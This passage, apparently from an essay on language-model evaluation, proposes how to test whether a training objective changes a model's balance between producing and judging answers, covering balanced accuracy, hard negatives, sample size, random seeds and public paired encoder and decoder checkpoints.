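The tests would then have to measure production and judgement without fine-tuning. Every model should judge the same pool of answers, with hard negatives among the wrong ones, and then its own answers separately. Balanced accuracy would give a judge that always returns the same verdict a score of only 50%, and a few worked examples in the prompt would help keep a base model from scoring badly just because the format is unfamiliar. The tests should compare models, or checkpoints, that answer equally well, because an objective that improves production and judgement together hasn't changed the balance. With 1,000 right and 1,000 wrong answers and accuracy near 80%, a difference of about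 2.5 points between two judges would be distinguishable from sampling noise. Results also vary between training runs, so each model would need to be trained with several random seeds.

Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. The paired models of Weller and colleagues are the best existing starting point, because the training data, the order of that data and more than 200 checkpoints are public. Researchers could already ask the encoder and the decoder to judge the same trivia answers. However, that test would confound the loss with the reading direction, and both objectives reward only prediction.

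The clearest changes in a model's judgement have come from experiments that kept the same loss but changed the training text. Li and colleagues paired answers with matching verdicts, and Ye and colleagues added corrected false starts to solutions.
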